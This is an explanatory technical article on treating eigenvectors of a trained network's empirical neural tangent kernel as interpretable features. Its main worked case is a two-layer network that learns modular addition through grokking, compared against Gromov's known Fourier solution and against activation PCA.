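# Eigenfunctions of the empirical neural tangent kernel as interpretable features

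## The kernel, its eigenvectors and why they might be features

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) of a neural network is a matrix that records, for every pair of inputs in a dataset, how similarly the network's outputs on them respond to small changes in its parameters. "Empirical" distinguishes this kernel of an actual, finite network from the idealised kernel that theorists derive for networks of infinite width. Like any symmetric matrix, the eNTK has eigenvectors, and an eigenvector can give each input in the dataset a number. In a small line of work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, researchers ask whether those numbers track properties the network has learned to detect.

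Suppose some images in a dataset show a dog's snout. A network trained on the dataset often learns to detect snouts even if nobody labelled them, and a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activations can tell images with snouts from those without at better than chance. This shows that the information is present, but not which function inside the network detects snouts. Researchers want to find that function, which takes an input and returns a number that is high when the property is present and low when it is not. A property written as such a function is a feature. If researchers know the feature independently, because they built the data or worked out the network's algorithm, it is a ground-truth feature.

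Nobody has a principled rule for where in a network to look for features. Early work often assumed that single neurons detected them, which turned out not to be true in general. Researchers now mostly look at linear combinations of the neurons in one layer, such as those that sparse autoencoders find. In the post *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025), Jennifer Lin calls this choice, too, "essentially a guess" and proposes taking candidate features from a theory of how networks learn.

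*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025), the paper behind the post, is the main source on the method. It computes eigenvectors of the kernel for trained networks and compares them with known features. The first version, from October 2025, covered two small models, the toy model of superposition (a tiny network that has to store more features than it has neurons) and a two-layer network that learned modular addition. A later revision added a one-layer Transformer trained on the same arithmetic. In the fourth version, from May 2026, a pretrained language model, Gemma-3-270M, replaces the toy model as one of the three main settings. The machine-learning conference ICML lists this version under the same title.

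### The Jacobian and the kernel

Take a network with parameters θₚ and C outputs fᵢ(x), and a dataset of N inputs xₙ. The Jacobian J is the table of all the derivatives ∂fᵢ(xₙ)/∂θₚ, with a row for every pair of input and output and a column for every parameter. The eNTK is K = JJᵀ. Its entries are the inner products between rows of J:

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂fᵢ(x)/∂θₚ · ∂fⱼ(x′)/∂θₚ

A large positive entry means that parameter changes that raise output i on x also tend to raise output j on x′. A zero entry means that, to first order, moving the parameters along one output's gradient does not change the other output. The derivatives depend on the weights, and feature-finding uses the weights at the end of training.

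An eigenmode is an eigenvector v of K with its eigenvalue λ, so that Kv = λv. No eigenvalue is negative. If λ is positive, u = Jᵀv/√λ is a unit vector in parameter space and Ju = √λ v, so moving the parameters a small distance ε along u changes the outputs over the whole dataset by ε√λ v. The leading eigenmode is therefore the pattern of output changes that a parameter change of given size can produce most strongly. Modes with eigenvalue zero are patterns that no small parameter change produces.

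The full kernel has four indices, two for inputs and two for outputs, but an eigendecomposition applies to a matrix, which has two. Lin reduces the kernel to a matrix in two ways. The per-class kernel keeps only one output i, which leaves the N × N matrix Kᵢᵢ(x, x′). Its eigenvectors have one entry per input, the same shape as a feature evaluated on a dataset. The flattened kernel combines the blocks for all pairs of outputs into one matrix with NC rows. For Lin's two-layer addition network, with 841 inputs and 29 outputs, the flattened kernel has 24,389 rows and the per-class kernel has 841. The flattened kernel is more complete, but its eigenvectors have an entry for every input and output pair, so comparing one with a feature requires deciding how to spread the feature over the outputs.

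A layerwise kernel restricts the sum over p to the parameters of one layer, and it can take either the per-class or the flattened form. The full kernel is the sum of the layerwise kernels. *Train Faster, Perform Better* (2024) uses this identity to study the modules of a network separately, and Lin uses it to work out which layer a feature is in. If one layer has much larger gradients than the others, it will dominate the sum, and the full kernel's leading eigenmodes will mostly be that layer's.

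For a single weight matrix the layerwise kernel has a revealing form. Let r(x) be the activations that enter the matrix and bᵢ(x) the derivative of output i with respect to what comes out of it. If the matrix acts once on each input, the chain rule makes the gradient of output i the outer product of bᵢ(x) and r(x), and so

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = (bᵢ(x) · bⱼ(x′)) (r(x) · r(x′))

The right-hand factor is an entry of the Gram matrix of the activations, the table of their inner products. Principal component analysis of activations (activation PCA) also uses this matrix. The left-hand factor measures whether the rest of the network uses the matrix's output in the same way on both inputs. Lin derives this pattern for the layers of a Transformer. At the last linear layer, the left-hand factor is constant for each output and the per-class kernel is just the Gram matrix of the activations, so the method reduces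 to activation PCA without the usual subtraction of the mean. In earlier layers, the two methods can give different results.

### How training moves along eigenvectors

The reason to care about this particular matrix comes from gradient descent. With loss L and learning rate η, a step changes each parameter by −η ∂L/∂θₚ. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs on the training inputs, so

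Δθₚ = −η Σₙ Σⱼ ∂L/∂fⱼ(xₙ) · ∂fⱼ(xₙ)/∂θₚ

To first order, output i on any input x changes by Σₚ ∂fᵢ(x)/∂θₚ · Δθₚ. Substituting the step gives

Δfᵢ(x) = −η Σₙ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ(x, xₙ) · ∂L/∂fⱼ(xₙ)

An error on the training input xₙ thus changes the output on x in proportion to the kernel entry for x and xₙ, whether or not x is in the training set. This holds for any differentiable network at any point in training, provided the step is small.

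If the loss is half the summed squared error, its derivative ∂L/∂f is the residual r = f − y, the output minus the target. When r is the vector of residuals on all training inputs, each step changes it to (I − ηK)r. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ. If K stays the same during training, t steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, which is close to exp(−ηλt) for small ηλ. The network therefore fits the part of the target that lies along high-eigenvalue eigenvectors first and the rest later, sometimes much later.

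Adding up the steps gives the function at the end of training. Write K(x, X) for the row of kernel entries between x and the training inputs X. Each step adds −ηK(x, X)r to the output on x, and the successive residuals r₀, (I − ηK)r₀, (I − ηK)²r₀ and so on form a geometric series. For an invertible K and a small enough learning rate, η times the sum of that series is K⁻¹r₀. Hence

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

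where f₀ is the function before training. If f₀ is zero, this is K(x, X)K⁻¹y, known as kernel regression: the prediction for a new input is a combination of the training targets, with weights that come from gradient similarity.

Everything after the first-order step assumed that K stays constant. In the lazy regime, the parameters move so little during training that this holds, and the network behaves as a linear model in its parameters. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which introduced the kernel, proved that fully connected networks approach this regime as their layers become infinitely wide, if the activation functions are smooth enough and the weights are suitably scaled. In that limit, the kernel does not depend on the random initial weights and does not change during training.

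Their experiments show how finite networks differ from the infinite-width limit. Over 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel of a network of width 500 visibly grew, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. They also computed the leading modes for 512 handwritten digits with the wider network and found eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so an error along the first mode should decay about 42 times as fast as one along the second. The first mode was nearly constant over all the digits, which is common when the mean is not subtracted and matters for the alignment scores discussed later. Jacot and colleagues then set a target that differed from the network's starting function only by a multiple of the second mode, and trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The wider the network, the more closely its function followed the straight line to the target and the predicted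 exponential decay.

### A conjecture outside the lazy regime

In the networks where Lin looks for features, the parameters move a long way during training and the kernel changes with them, so the networks are not lazy. The training also departs from the derivation in other ways. The Transformer was trained on cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, and the addition networks were trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter and also shrinks the weights. Lin says explicitly that the theory serves only as initial motivation.

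The title of an online post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, states an older objection to any feature-finding of this sort ("GP" stands for Gaussian process, a related description of wide networks). If the kernel is the same after training as before, its similarities were already present at random initialisation, and it is hard to see how they could reflect anything learned. Lin responds by using the kernel at the end of training, which can differ from the initial one. Lin's eNTK hypothesis is that the regression formula with this final kernel approximates the function the network has learned. This is a separate proposal from the lazy-regime theorem, and the derivation above does not support it, because that derivation used the same kernel at every training step. According to Lin, earlier researchers have confirmed the approximation in some situations, but nobody yet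 knows in general when it holds.

To connect the hypothesis to features, Lin argues that the eigenvalues of trained networks often fall off very steeply. If the formula describes the network well, it should still do so without the modes that have small eigenvalues, and the leading eigenvectors should then contain most of the information about how the network computes its outputs.

This inference has a gap in it. Written out mode by mode for a zero starting function, the formula is

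f(x) = Σₘ K(x, X)vₘ ⟨vₘ, y⟩ / λₘ

On the training inputs, K(X, X)vₘ = λₘvₘ, so the eigenvalue cancels and mode m contributes ⟨vₘ, y⟩vₘ. After training to completion, a mode with a tiny eigenvalue therefore contributes as much to the fitted outputs as a mode with a huge one, if the targets have equal weight along both. Truncation is safe when the targets lie mostly in the leading eigenspace, which a steep spectrum does not guarantee. There is still some reason to expect the targets to lie there. Lin cites 2021 papers by Atanasov and colleagues and by Baratin and colleagues, who argued that training rotates the kernel's leading directions towards those that predict the outputs. The extent of this rotation in a given network has to be measured.

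Even if all of this holds, the theory doesn't imply that a single eigenvector should match a property that a person would name. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal, while the properties of real inputs are correlated; for example, photographs with wheels in them tend also to have roads. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) defines a network's features as the eigenfunctions of its kernel. That is a sensible convention for analysing why networks prefer some cues over others. For interpretability, however, the claim that eigenfunctions are features is a conjecture motivated by theory, not a definition, and the way to test it is to compare eigenfunctions with features established by other means.

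### From eigenvectors to eigenfunctions

An eigenvector supplies numbers only for the inputs that went into the matrix, whereas a detector has to work on any input. The object that does is an eigenfunction. Let the inputs follow a distribution ρ, and take the kernel for a single output. The integral operator T turns a function g into another function,

(Tg)(x) = ∫ K(x, s) g(s) dρ(s)

which is an average of g over all inputs s, weighted by their similarity to x. An eigenfunction φ is a function that T only rescales: Tφ = λφ. With a finite dataset in place of ρ, the integral becomes the average (1/N) Σₙ K(x, xₙ)φ(xₙ). If x is itself one of the N inputs, this is the eigenvector equation of the matrix K again, except that the matrix eigenvalues are N times as large.

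The same average also makes sense when x is not in the dataset. Write ψ(xₙ) for the entries of an eigenvector and drop the constant factors, and the result is the score that Lin uses for new inputs:

F(x) = Σₙ ψ(xₙ) K(xₙ, x)

On an input from the dataset, F returns λ times the eigenvector's entry, so F/λ extends the eigenvector to inputs outside the dataset. This is called the Nyström extension. Conventions for the prefactor differ; *Toward Large Kernel Models* (2023), for instance, gives a short proof of a version with 1/√λ, which gives the eigenfunction unit length in the kernel's own function space. For a single mode, the choice changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of the inputs. *Deep Diffusion Maps* (2025) derives how to extend eigenfunctions from one sample to another from the same distribution. Extending them from M inputs to a larger set of N reduces the computation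 from the order of N³ to the order of NM².

Eigenvectors and eigenfunctions depend on the chosen inputs as well as on the network. Unlike a neuron's activation, the score F on a given sentence depends on the other sentences in the dataset, because F is a sum over the dataset and the eigenvector ψ changes when the dataset does.

### A linear model by hand

A simple example is a linear model with two parameters, f(x) = w · x, and three inputs: (2, 0), (2, 0) again, and (0, 1). The derivative of f with respect to w is the input, so J is the table of inputs and K is the matrix of their inner products. The rows of K are (4, 4, 0), (4, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

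The eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 0. The first eigenvector, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has equal entries for the first two inputs and zero for the third. The second, (0, 0, 1), is nonzero only for the third input. The last, (1, −1, 0)/√2, would distinguish the two copies of (2, 0), but its eigenvalue is zero because no change in w can give identical inputs different outputs. In gradient descent, an error common to the first two inputs decays as exp(−8ηt) and an error on the third as exp(−ηt).

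The new input (1, 1) has kernel entries 2, 2 and 1 with the three inputs. Putting these into F gives the last column below.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | F at (2, 0) | F at (0, 1) | F at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 5.66 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new input's score on the first mode is half that of (2, 0), and its score on the second equals that of (0, 1). In general, F(x) = 2√2 x₁ for the first mode and F(x) = x₂ for the second, where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the input, so each mode detects only one coordinate.

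The weights w do not appear in K, so the eigenmodes are the same before and after training, whatever the targets. They describe the structure of the data and not anything the model learned. They also depend on how often each point appears in the data. With one copy of (2, 0) and five copies of (0, 1), the nonzero eigenvalues become 4 and 5, and the leading mode now depends on the second coordinate. Lim and colleagues prove a general version of this for the linear kernel when the data form Gaussian clusters. The eigenfunctions are inner products with fixed directions, which are determined by the cluster centres and cluster sizes, and larger clusters raise the eigenvalues of the directions near them.

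A nonlinear network's kernel depends on its weights, but Lin points out that the kernel's eigenstructure already carries information about the architecture and the dataset at initialisation. When eigenmodes match known features, it is therefore necessary to rule out that the match was already in the data. The obvious checks are to run the same analysis on the untrained network and to compare with PCA on the raw inputs or the activations.

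### Measuring alignment

Cosine alignment measures how closely an eigenvector v matches a ground-truth feature. If g is the vector of the feature's values on the N inputs, the alignment is |⟨v, g⟩| / (‖v‖ ‖g‖), which is 1 if v and g are equal up to scale and 0 if they are orthogonal. The formula uses the absolute value because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary.

The comparison is often between a group of eigenvectors and a group of features. Lin looks for a cliff, a sharp drop in the ordered eigenvalues, and treats the eigenvectors above it as one block. A cliff is defined as a "qualitatively" large drop, so where a block ends is partly a matter of judgement. Let the k columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the block, and let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis for the span of d feature vectors. The subspace overlap is the sum of the squared inner products between every column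 of U and every column of V, or ‖UᵀV‖² in the Frobenius norm. It ranges from 0 to the smaller of k and d, and reaches that maximum when one subspace contains the other.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the same quantity to compare attention heads in language models. In its toy case, both subspaces take their basis vectors from one orthonormal set, and the overlap is the number of vectors they share. In general, the overlap is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces, so many partial matches can add up to the same score as a few exact ones. The overlap also doesn't depend on eigenvalues, so the weakest mode in a block counts as much as the strongest.

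An overlap means little without its chance level, which is easy to derive. Let P = VVᵀ be the projection onto the feature subspace and Q = UUᵀ the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace that points in a uniformly random direction. The overlap equals the trace of QP. Averaged over all directions, Q cannot favour any of them, so its average is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is always k, so the multiple must be k/N. The expected overlap is then (k/N) times the trace of P, that is

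kd/N

When k = d = 1, this means that the squared cosine between a random vector and a feature averages 1/N. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) makes the same argument for subspaces of equal dimension, and its simulations in 2,048 dimensions agree. Lin's random controls agree too. For a block of 56 eigenvectors, a family of 28 features and 841 inputs in the two-layer addition network, the expected overlap is 28 · 56/841 ≈ 1.86 out of a possible 28, and Lin reports control values of 1.83 and 1.80.

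This level is easy to beat, because nearly anything with structure will overlap more than random subspaces do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the overlap divided by the dimension to test whether the same directions encode a persona across four domains of text: medicine, code, finance and sports. The persona score is 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 0.00078, but the corresponding directions for writing style score 0.801. Random subspaces are therefore a poor substitute for the alternatives one worries about.

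For eNTK eigenmodes, one such alternative is the constant vector. Jacot and colleagues found a nearly constant leading mode on handwritten digits, and such a mode aligns with any feature whose average is not zero. If a yes-or-no feature is present in a fraction q of the inputs, the cosine between its vector and the constant vector is √q. A feature present in a quarter of the inputs therefore has a cosine of 0.5 with the constant vector, even though that vector does not distinguish between any two inputs. Subtracting the mean from each feature vector removes this effect.

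The eigenvectors are also not always unique. When two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span gives another valid pair. For f = w · x with the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the kernel is the identity matrix and both eigenvalues are 1. A numerical routine may return (1, 0) and (0, 1) or (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and both pairs are correct. A feature that marks the first input has cosine 1 with an eigenvector from the first pair, but 0.71 with both from the second. When more eigenvalues are equal, a feature can be missed entirely. If it lies in the span of 56 eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, its cosine with each of them may be only 0.13. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause the same problem in practice, because a slight change in the network or the data can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle.

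The subspace overlap does not change under such rotations, which is the main reason to use it for blocks, but it cannot identify the individual features. Lin writes in *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* that eigenvectors align with ground-truth features "up to modest rotations". When the eigenvalues are equal, the kernel contains no information about which rotation to apply. The analyst has to choose one using other information, such as a known symmetry of the task, so a one-to-one match that appears only after the rotation is partly a result of that choice.

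## A two-layer network that learned modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 29, for example, 20 + 15 equals 6, because 35 is 6 more than 29. Small networks can learn the task, and researchers know a set of weights that solves it, so they can compare the eigenmodes with ground-truth features.

### The task and the network

Lin trains a network to compute a + b mod p for p = 29. The numbers a and b run from 0 to 28, which gives 29² = 841 pairs. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 29 entries with a 1 at the number's position and 0 everywhere else, so an input x has 58 entries. This encoding contains no information about order, so the vector for 4 is as far from the vector for 5 as it is from the vector for 20. The network trains on 70% of the pairs, about 589, and the rest form the test set.

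The network has 512 hidden units, no biases and 29 outputs, one for each possible answer:

f(x) = W²(W¹x)²

The superscripts on W number the layers, while the 2 outside the bracket is an exponent, applied to each hidden unit separately. Because the input is one-hot, hidden unit m adds one weight for a and one for b to get hₘ(x). It then outputs hₘ(x)², and each network output is a weighted sum of these squares. The target is 1 at the right answer and 0 at the other 28. Training uses squared error loss and the AdamW optimiser.

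During training the network groks, meaning that it generalises long after it fits the training data. Accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100% while accuracy on the test pairs is still 0%, and test accuracy later climbs quickly to 100%. In the run that Lin reports, the climb begins around epoch 75 and ends around epoch 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The kernel explains why test accuracy is 0% before the climb, when random guessing would give about 3.4%.

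### Gromov's solution

Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an explicit set of weights for this architecture. Each hidden unit has two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, and a frequency k between 1 and 14. With ω = 2πk/p, the unit's input weights are cos(ωa + φ₁) for the number a and cos(ωb + φ₂) for the number b, and its weight to the output for answer q is cos(ωq + φ₁ + φ₂).

Write A = ωa + φ₁ and B = ωb + φ₂. The unit adds cos A and cos B and squares the sum, which gives

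(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Squaring therefore produces waves in a + b and a − b, although the first layer only had waves in a and in b. The output weight multiplies all five terms. Multiplying cos(A + B) produces ½ cos(ω(a + b − q)), in which the phases cancel. Every other resulting term keeps some combination of φ₁ and φ₂. If the phases vary randomly from unit to unit, those terms are out of phase with one another and mostly cancel in the sum over units.

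The remaining term is a sum over frequencies of cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p). For k from 1 to 14, this sum is 14 if q is the right answer and −½ otherwise. If the 512 units share the 14 frequencies equally, the right output is about 256 and each wrong one is about −9, plus random leftover terms with a standard deviation of about 23. This margin is large enough for the network to answer every pair correctly.

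The ground-truth features follow from this. The Fourier family in a consists of cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for k from 1 to 14, which makes 28 functions. Higher frequencies only repeat these. The families in b, a + b and a − b also have 28 functions each.

The cancellation requires the phases to be independent as well as random. If every unit had φ₁ = φ₂, the term ½ cos 2A would leave ¼ cos(ω(2a − q)), which peaks at q = 2a, and the term in 2B would likewise produce a peak at q = 2b. Both spurious peaks are half as high as the true one, so the network would still answer correctly, but its output would no longer be a clean indicator of a + b.

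Researchers disagree about whether training finds Gromov's weights. Lin says the trained network approximately learns them. *Why Do You Grok?*, a theoretical analysis of modular addition, notes that Gromov's claim did not seem to hold in its authors' experience with gradient descent. A solution of this general type has broader support. Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, found that networks that solve modular arithmetic learn block-circulant features, which are matrices made of blocks whose entries are constant along each diagonal. Within a block, the entry for two numbers depends only on their difference, and the block's eigenvectors are Fourier waves whatever the entries are. This finding fits many solutions besides Gromov's, because it does not determine which frequencies a network uses or how strongly it uses them.

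### Two cliffs of 56 modes

Lin computes the per-class kernel of the trained network and averages its spectrum over the 29 outputs. The spectrum has two cliffs, each at the end of a block of 56 eigenmodes. Each Fourier family has 28 dimensions, so each block is the right size to contain two families.

Subspace overlap measures how closely each block aligns with a given family, with a maximum of 28 for a single family. The first block has an overlap of 27.54 with the family in a and 0.13 with the sum family. The second block has an overlap of 0.27 with the family in a and 26.53 with the sum family. Random vectors stay near the chance level of 1.86. Lin finds the same strong alignment for the partner families, b in the first block and a − b in the second. The two-cliff spectrum also appears for p = 19, 23 and 31, where the blocks have 36, 44 and 60 modes.

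On their face these are excellent numbers, but the more telling comparison is with the same network before training.

### Why the first cliff exists before training

Lin reports that the first block overlaps with the families in a and b already at initialisation, and attributes this to the structure of the kernel. The calculation is short. Write w for the weight from hidden unit m to the output in question. The derivative of that output with respect to the first-layer weight from input entry j to unit m is 2w hₘ(x)xⱼ. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs and summing over j and m gives the layer-1 kernel:

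K(x, x′) = 4 (x · x′) Σₘ wₘ² hₘ(x) hₘ(x′)

For one-hot inputs, x · x′ is the number of positions in which the two pairs agree. This equals [a = a′] + [b = b′], where each bracket is 1 if the equality inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Before training, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. The product hₘ(x)hₘ(x′) then averages to zero unless the two inputs share a weight, and in general its average is proportional to x · x′. The expected kernel is therefore proportional to (x · x′)², which is

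[a = a′] + [b = b′] + 2[a = a′][b = b′]

We can find the eigenfunctions by applying the kernel's three terms separately. For a mean-zero function of a alone, the first term sums over the p inputs with the same a, which multiplies the function by p. The second term sums the function over all a, which gives zero, and the third multiplies it by 2. These functions therefore have eigenvalue p + 2, as do mean-zero functions of b alone, and together they span 2(p − 1) dimensions. The constant function has eigenvalue 2p + 2, and functions orthogonal to all of these have eigenvalue 2.

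For p = 29, the eigenvalues are 60 once, 31 for 56 modes and 2 for the remaining 784. The first cliff is the drop from 31 to 2, and its position at 56 follows from the number of independent mean-zero functions of a and of b. With Gaussian weights, the second layer's expected kernel is proportional to 2 + (x · x′)², which has the same eigenspaces and only raises the eigenvalue of the constant function, to 1,742. That probably explains the single, very large leading mode that the third version of Lin's paper mentions in passing. A network with 512 hidden units will deviate somewhat from these averages, but the drop is more than fifteenfold, so it should still be visible.

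PCA on the one-hot input vectors would find the first block exactly, without the network. The Gram matrix of these inputs, with entries x · x′, has eigenvalue 58 once, 29 for the same 56 modes, and 0 for the rest.

*Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* goes further and suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the kernel at initialisation. The overlap does not support this. A mean-zero function of a is a list of 29 numbers that sum to zero, so these functions form a 28-dimensional space. The Fourier family in a has 28 independent members, so it spans the whole space. Other sets of functions also span it, such as the 29 functions that are 1 at a single value of a and 0 elsewhere, each with its mean subtracted. The block's overlap with those is therefore also 27.54. This overlap means that the block contains nearly every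 function that depends on a alone, and it would be the same for a network that used no waves.

### What produces the second cliff

The same argument applies to the second block. All frequencies together span every mean-zero function of a + b, so an overlap of 26.53 means that the block contains almost all functions of the sum, whichever basis is used. Here, though, the one-hot inputs do not explain the result.

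The space of functions on the 841 pairs splits into the constant functions and 30 mutually orthogonal families, each of dimension 28 (1 + 30 · 28 = 841). One family consists of the mean-zero functions of b, and the others consist of the mean-zero functions of a + cb for each c from 0 to 28. The value c = 0 gives the family in a, c = 1 the sum and c = 28 the difference, because 28 equals −1 modulo 29. In the expected kernel before training, the families in a and b stand out and the other 28 are tied. After training, the sum and the difference have risen above the other 26, so training must have caused the change.

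For the sum family, this finding is less informative than it may seem, because the targets themselves span that family and the constant. The target for the answer q is the function that is 1 when a + b = q and 0 otherwise. Atanasov et al. and Baratin et al. argued that a kernel's leading directions rotate towards the targets. If so, the kernel will acquire functions of a + b no matter how the network computes them.

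The difference family is more informative, because no target depends on a − b. It follows from Gromov's weights, since squaring cos A + cos B produces cos(A + B) and cos(A − B) with equal strength. Averaging over the phases gives the full kernel for those weights. The table lists its eigenvalues for p = 29, with one unit per frequency and weights of amplitude 1 in both layers. Only the ratios within a column matter.

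| Functions of | Number of modes | Before training, layer 1 | Gromov's weights, layer 1 | Gromov's weights, layer 2 | Gromov's weights, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (constant) | 1 | 60 | 812 | 11,774 | 12,586 |
| a alone or b alone | 56 | 31 | 420.5 | 52.6 | 473.1 |
| a + b or a − b | 56 | 2 | 29 | 210.3 | 239.3 |
| all other combinations | 728 | 2 | 29 | 0 | 29 |

The last column has the spectrum that Lin observed: one large mode, a block of 56, a second block of 56, and then a drop. The relative size of the weights in the two layers affects the heights of the steps but not the block sizes.

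The bottom row does provide some evidence about waves. Suppose a hidden unit had frequency 1 for a and frequency 2 for b. Its square would contain waves in a + 2b and a − 2b, which belong to other families. In general, a unit stays within the sum and difference families only if it has one frequency and uses it for both numbers. If many units mixed frequencies, layer 2 would lift some of the other 26 families too, and the edge after the second block would blur. The sharp edge and the presence of the difference family are therefore better evidence for Fourier features than the high overlap scores are. This evidence is still indirect, and it can't show whether the network has Gromov's exact phases. Taking the Fourier transform of each unit's weights would be a more direct check.

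In the table, the second cliff comes entirely from layer 2, the last linear layer, whose per-class kernel is the Gram matrix of the squared hidden units. Uncentred activation PCA on those squares would also find the sum and difference families, and would rank them above the families in a and b. So for a network with Gromov's weights, the gradients add no information about a + b to what the activations already provide. The eNTK conveniently puts the features of both layers into one spectrum, but this network is too simple to show an advantage over activation PCA.

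### Recovering single frequencies

A block of 56 modes does not by itself identify individual features. In the third version of the paper, Lin compares individual eigenvectors with individual Fourier functions and finds no one-to-one match. This is because the dataset is symmetric, in that adding a fixed number to every a, or to every b, only permutes the 841 pairs. In the idealised kernels of the table, the modes within a block have exactly equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of them is an equally valid set of eigenvectors.

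To choose a rotation, Lin orders the directions in a block by how smoothly they vary along the input axes. A graph Laplacian measures this. Link each input (a, b) to its neighbour (a + 1, b), and for any function g on the inputs add up the squared differences across all links:

gᵀLg = Σ (g(a + 1, b) − g(a, b))²

The matrix L in this formula is the Laplacian of the graph. If the columns of U are the 56 eigenvectors of the block, the eigenvectors of the 56 × 56 matrix UᵀLU give the combinations of modes that L separates. A wave of frequency k in a has the Laplacian eigenvalue 4 sin²(πk/p), which rises from 0.047 at k = 1 to 3.99 at k = 14, so the 14 frequencies separate. A function of b alone has the eigenvalue 0. The sine and cosine of one frequency have the same eigenvalue, so the phase remains arbitrary. For the second block, the links have to join inputs with the same difference whose sums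 differ by 1, and inputs with the same sum whose differences differ by 1.

After the rotation, the directions in the first block match single waves in a and b, and those in the second match single waves in a + b and a − b. The heat maps of cosine similarity in *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* use these rotated vectors.

To compute the rotation, the analyst must know which families the block contains and the cyclic order of the numbers, in which 5 comes after 4 and 0 comes after 28. Neither the one-hot inputs nor the eigenvalues contain that order, and the task does not fully determine it. Doubling every number modulo 29 keeps all correct sums correct but turns the wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 14, so the smoothest function becomes the roughest. If the analyst arranged the 29 values of a in a random circle, the same procedure would return smooth waves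 along that circle, with similarly high cosine scores, because the block contains nearly every function of a. A clean heat map therefore adds no evidence beyond the subspace overlap. The fourth version of the paper compares only subspaces for this network, which seems the better choice.

### Gradient ascent on a mode's score

In the third version, Lin also tries to interpret a mode without comparing it to a list of known features. The score F(x) that extends an eigenmode to new inputs can also be computed for inputs that are not one-hot, so Lin starts from a random input and uses gradient ascent to raise its score for a mode that corresponds to one Fourier frequency. The resulting input resembles a sinusoid of that frequency, so for frequency k, its entries rise and fall k times around the circle of numbers. Lin presents this as a proof of concept for interpreting eigenmodes without supervision.

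For modes in the first block, one can work out the result in advance. Take the expected kernel before training, (x · x′)², and a mode ψ that depends on a alone. Let s_a be the input's entries for the first number and T the total of its entries for the second. The score becomes

F = p Σ_a ψ(a) s_a² + 2T Σ_a ψ(a) s_a

and its derivative with respect to s_a is 2ψ(a)(p s_a + T). From a start with positive entries, gradient ascent raises the entries where ψ is positive and lowers those where it is negative. If ψ is a wave with k peaks, the input develops k peaks.

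The ascent therefore returns the wave that the rotation selected, and on average it would do the same in an untrained network. If the analyst had rotated the block towards a function that marks the value 7, the ascent would have produced an input with one peak at 7. The result does confirm that the score works on inputs outside the dataset. But the procedure is circular here as a way to find meaning without supervision, because the analyst had already supplied the cyclic order through the rotation. A fairer test would use a case with well-separated eigenvalues, where no rotation is necessary.

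### The kernel during grokking

Grokking requires the kernel to change, because a network that stayed in the lazy regime would do worse than guessing on the test set. For example, if the pair (3, 5), with the answer 8, is in the test set, kernel regression with the expected initial kernel distinguishes it from other pairs through the training pairs that share its 3 or its 5. None of those has the answer 8, because 3 + b is 8 only if b is 5. Their answers therefore receive higher scores than 8. The right answer ends up near the bottom for every test pair, which agrees with the 0% accuracy that Lin observed before grokking.

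*Why Do You Grok?* discusses a similar explanation from Kumar and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that grokking is a transition from an early kernel regime, in which the kernel is nearly fixed, to a regime in which the network learns features. They expected grokking only for training sets of intermediate size, because the network cannot generalise with too little data and generalises without delay with a lot of it. To support this, they used networks with one hidden layer on modular addition and rescaled the output, which roughly controls how fast the features change.

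Lin's two accounts of what the eigenmodes do in this period differ in emphasis. The third version describes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors separately. The first cliff in the eigenvalues is present from the start, and the second appears when test accuracy jumps, which *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* places around epoch 90. The rotated eigenvectors align with the sum and difference waves gradually, both before and after that point.

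The fourth version tracks only the overlap between the modes at positions 57 to 112 and the sum family. This overlap is small at initialisation and rises smoothly until about the end of the transition at epoch 100. Lin adds that its rate of increase has a local maximum around the onset, near epoch 75.

The accounts are compatible. A smooth rising curve has to be steepest somewhere, and accuracy can jump while the underlying quantities change gradually, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Once the contribution from a + b exceeds the misleading one from shared numbers, the answers for many test pairs change within a short time. Mallinar and colleagues observed sudden generalisation on modular arithmetic even in recursive feature machines, which are kernel methods that repeatedly re-estimate which input directions matter and do not use gradient descent. They conclude that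 such gains can come purely from learning task-relevant features.

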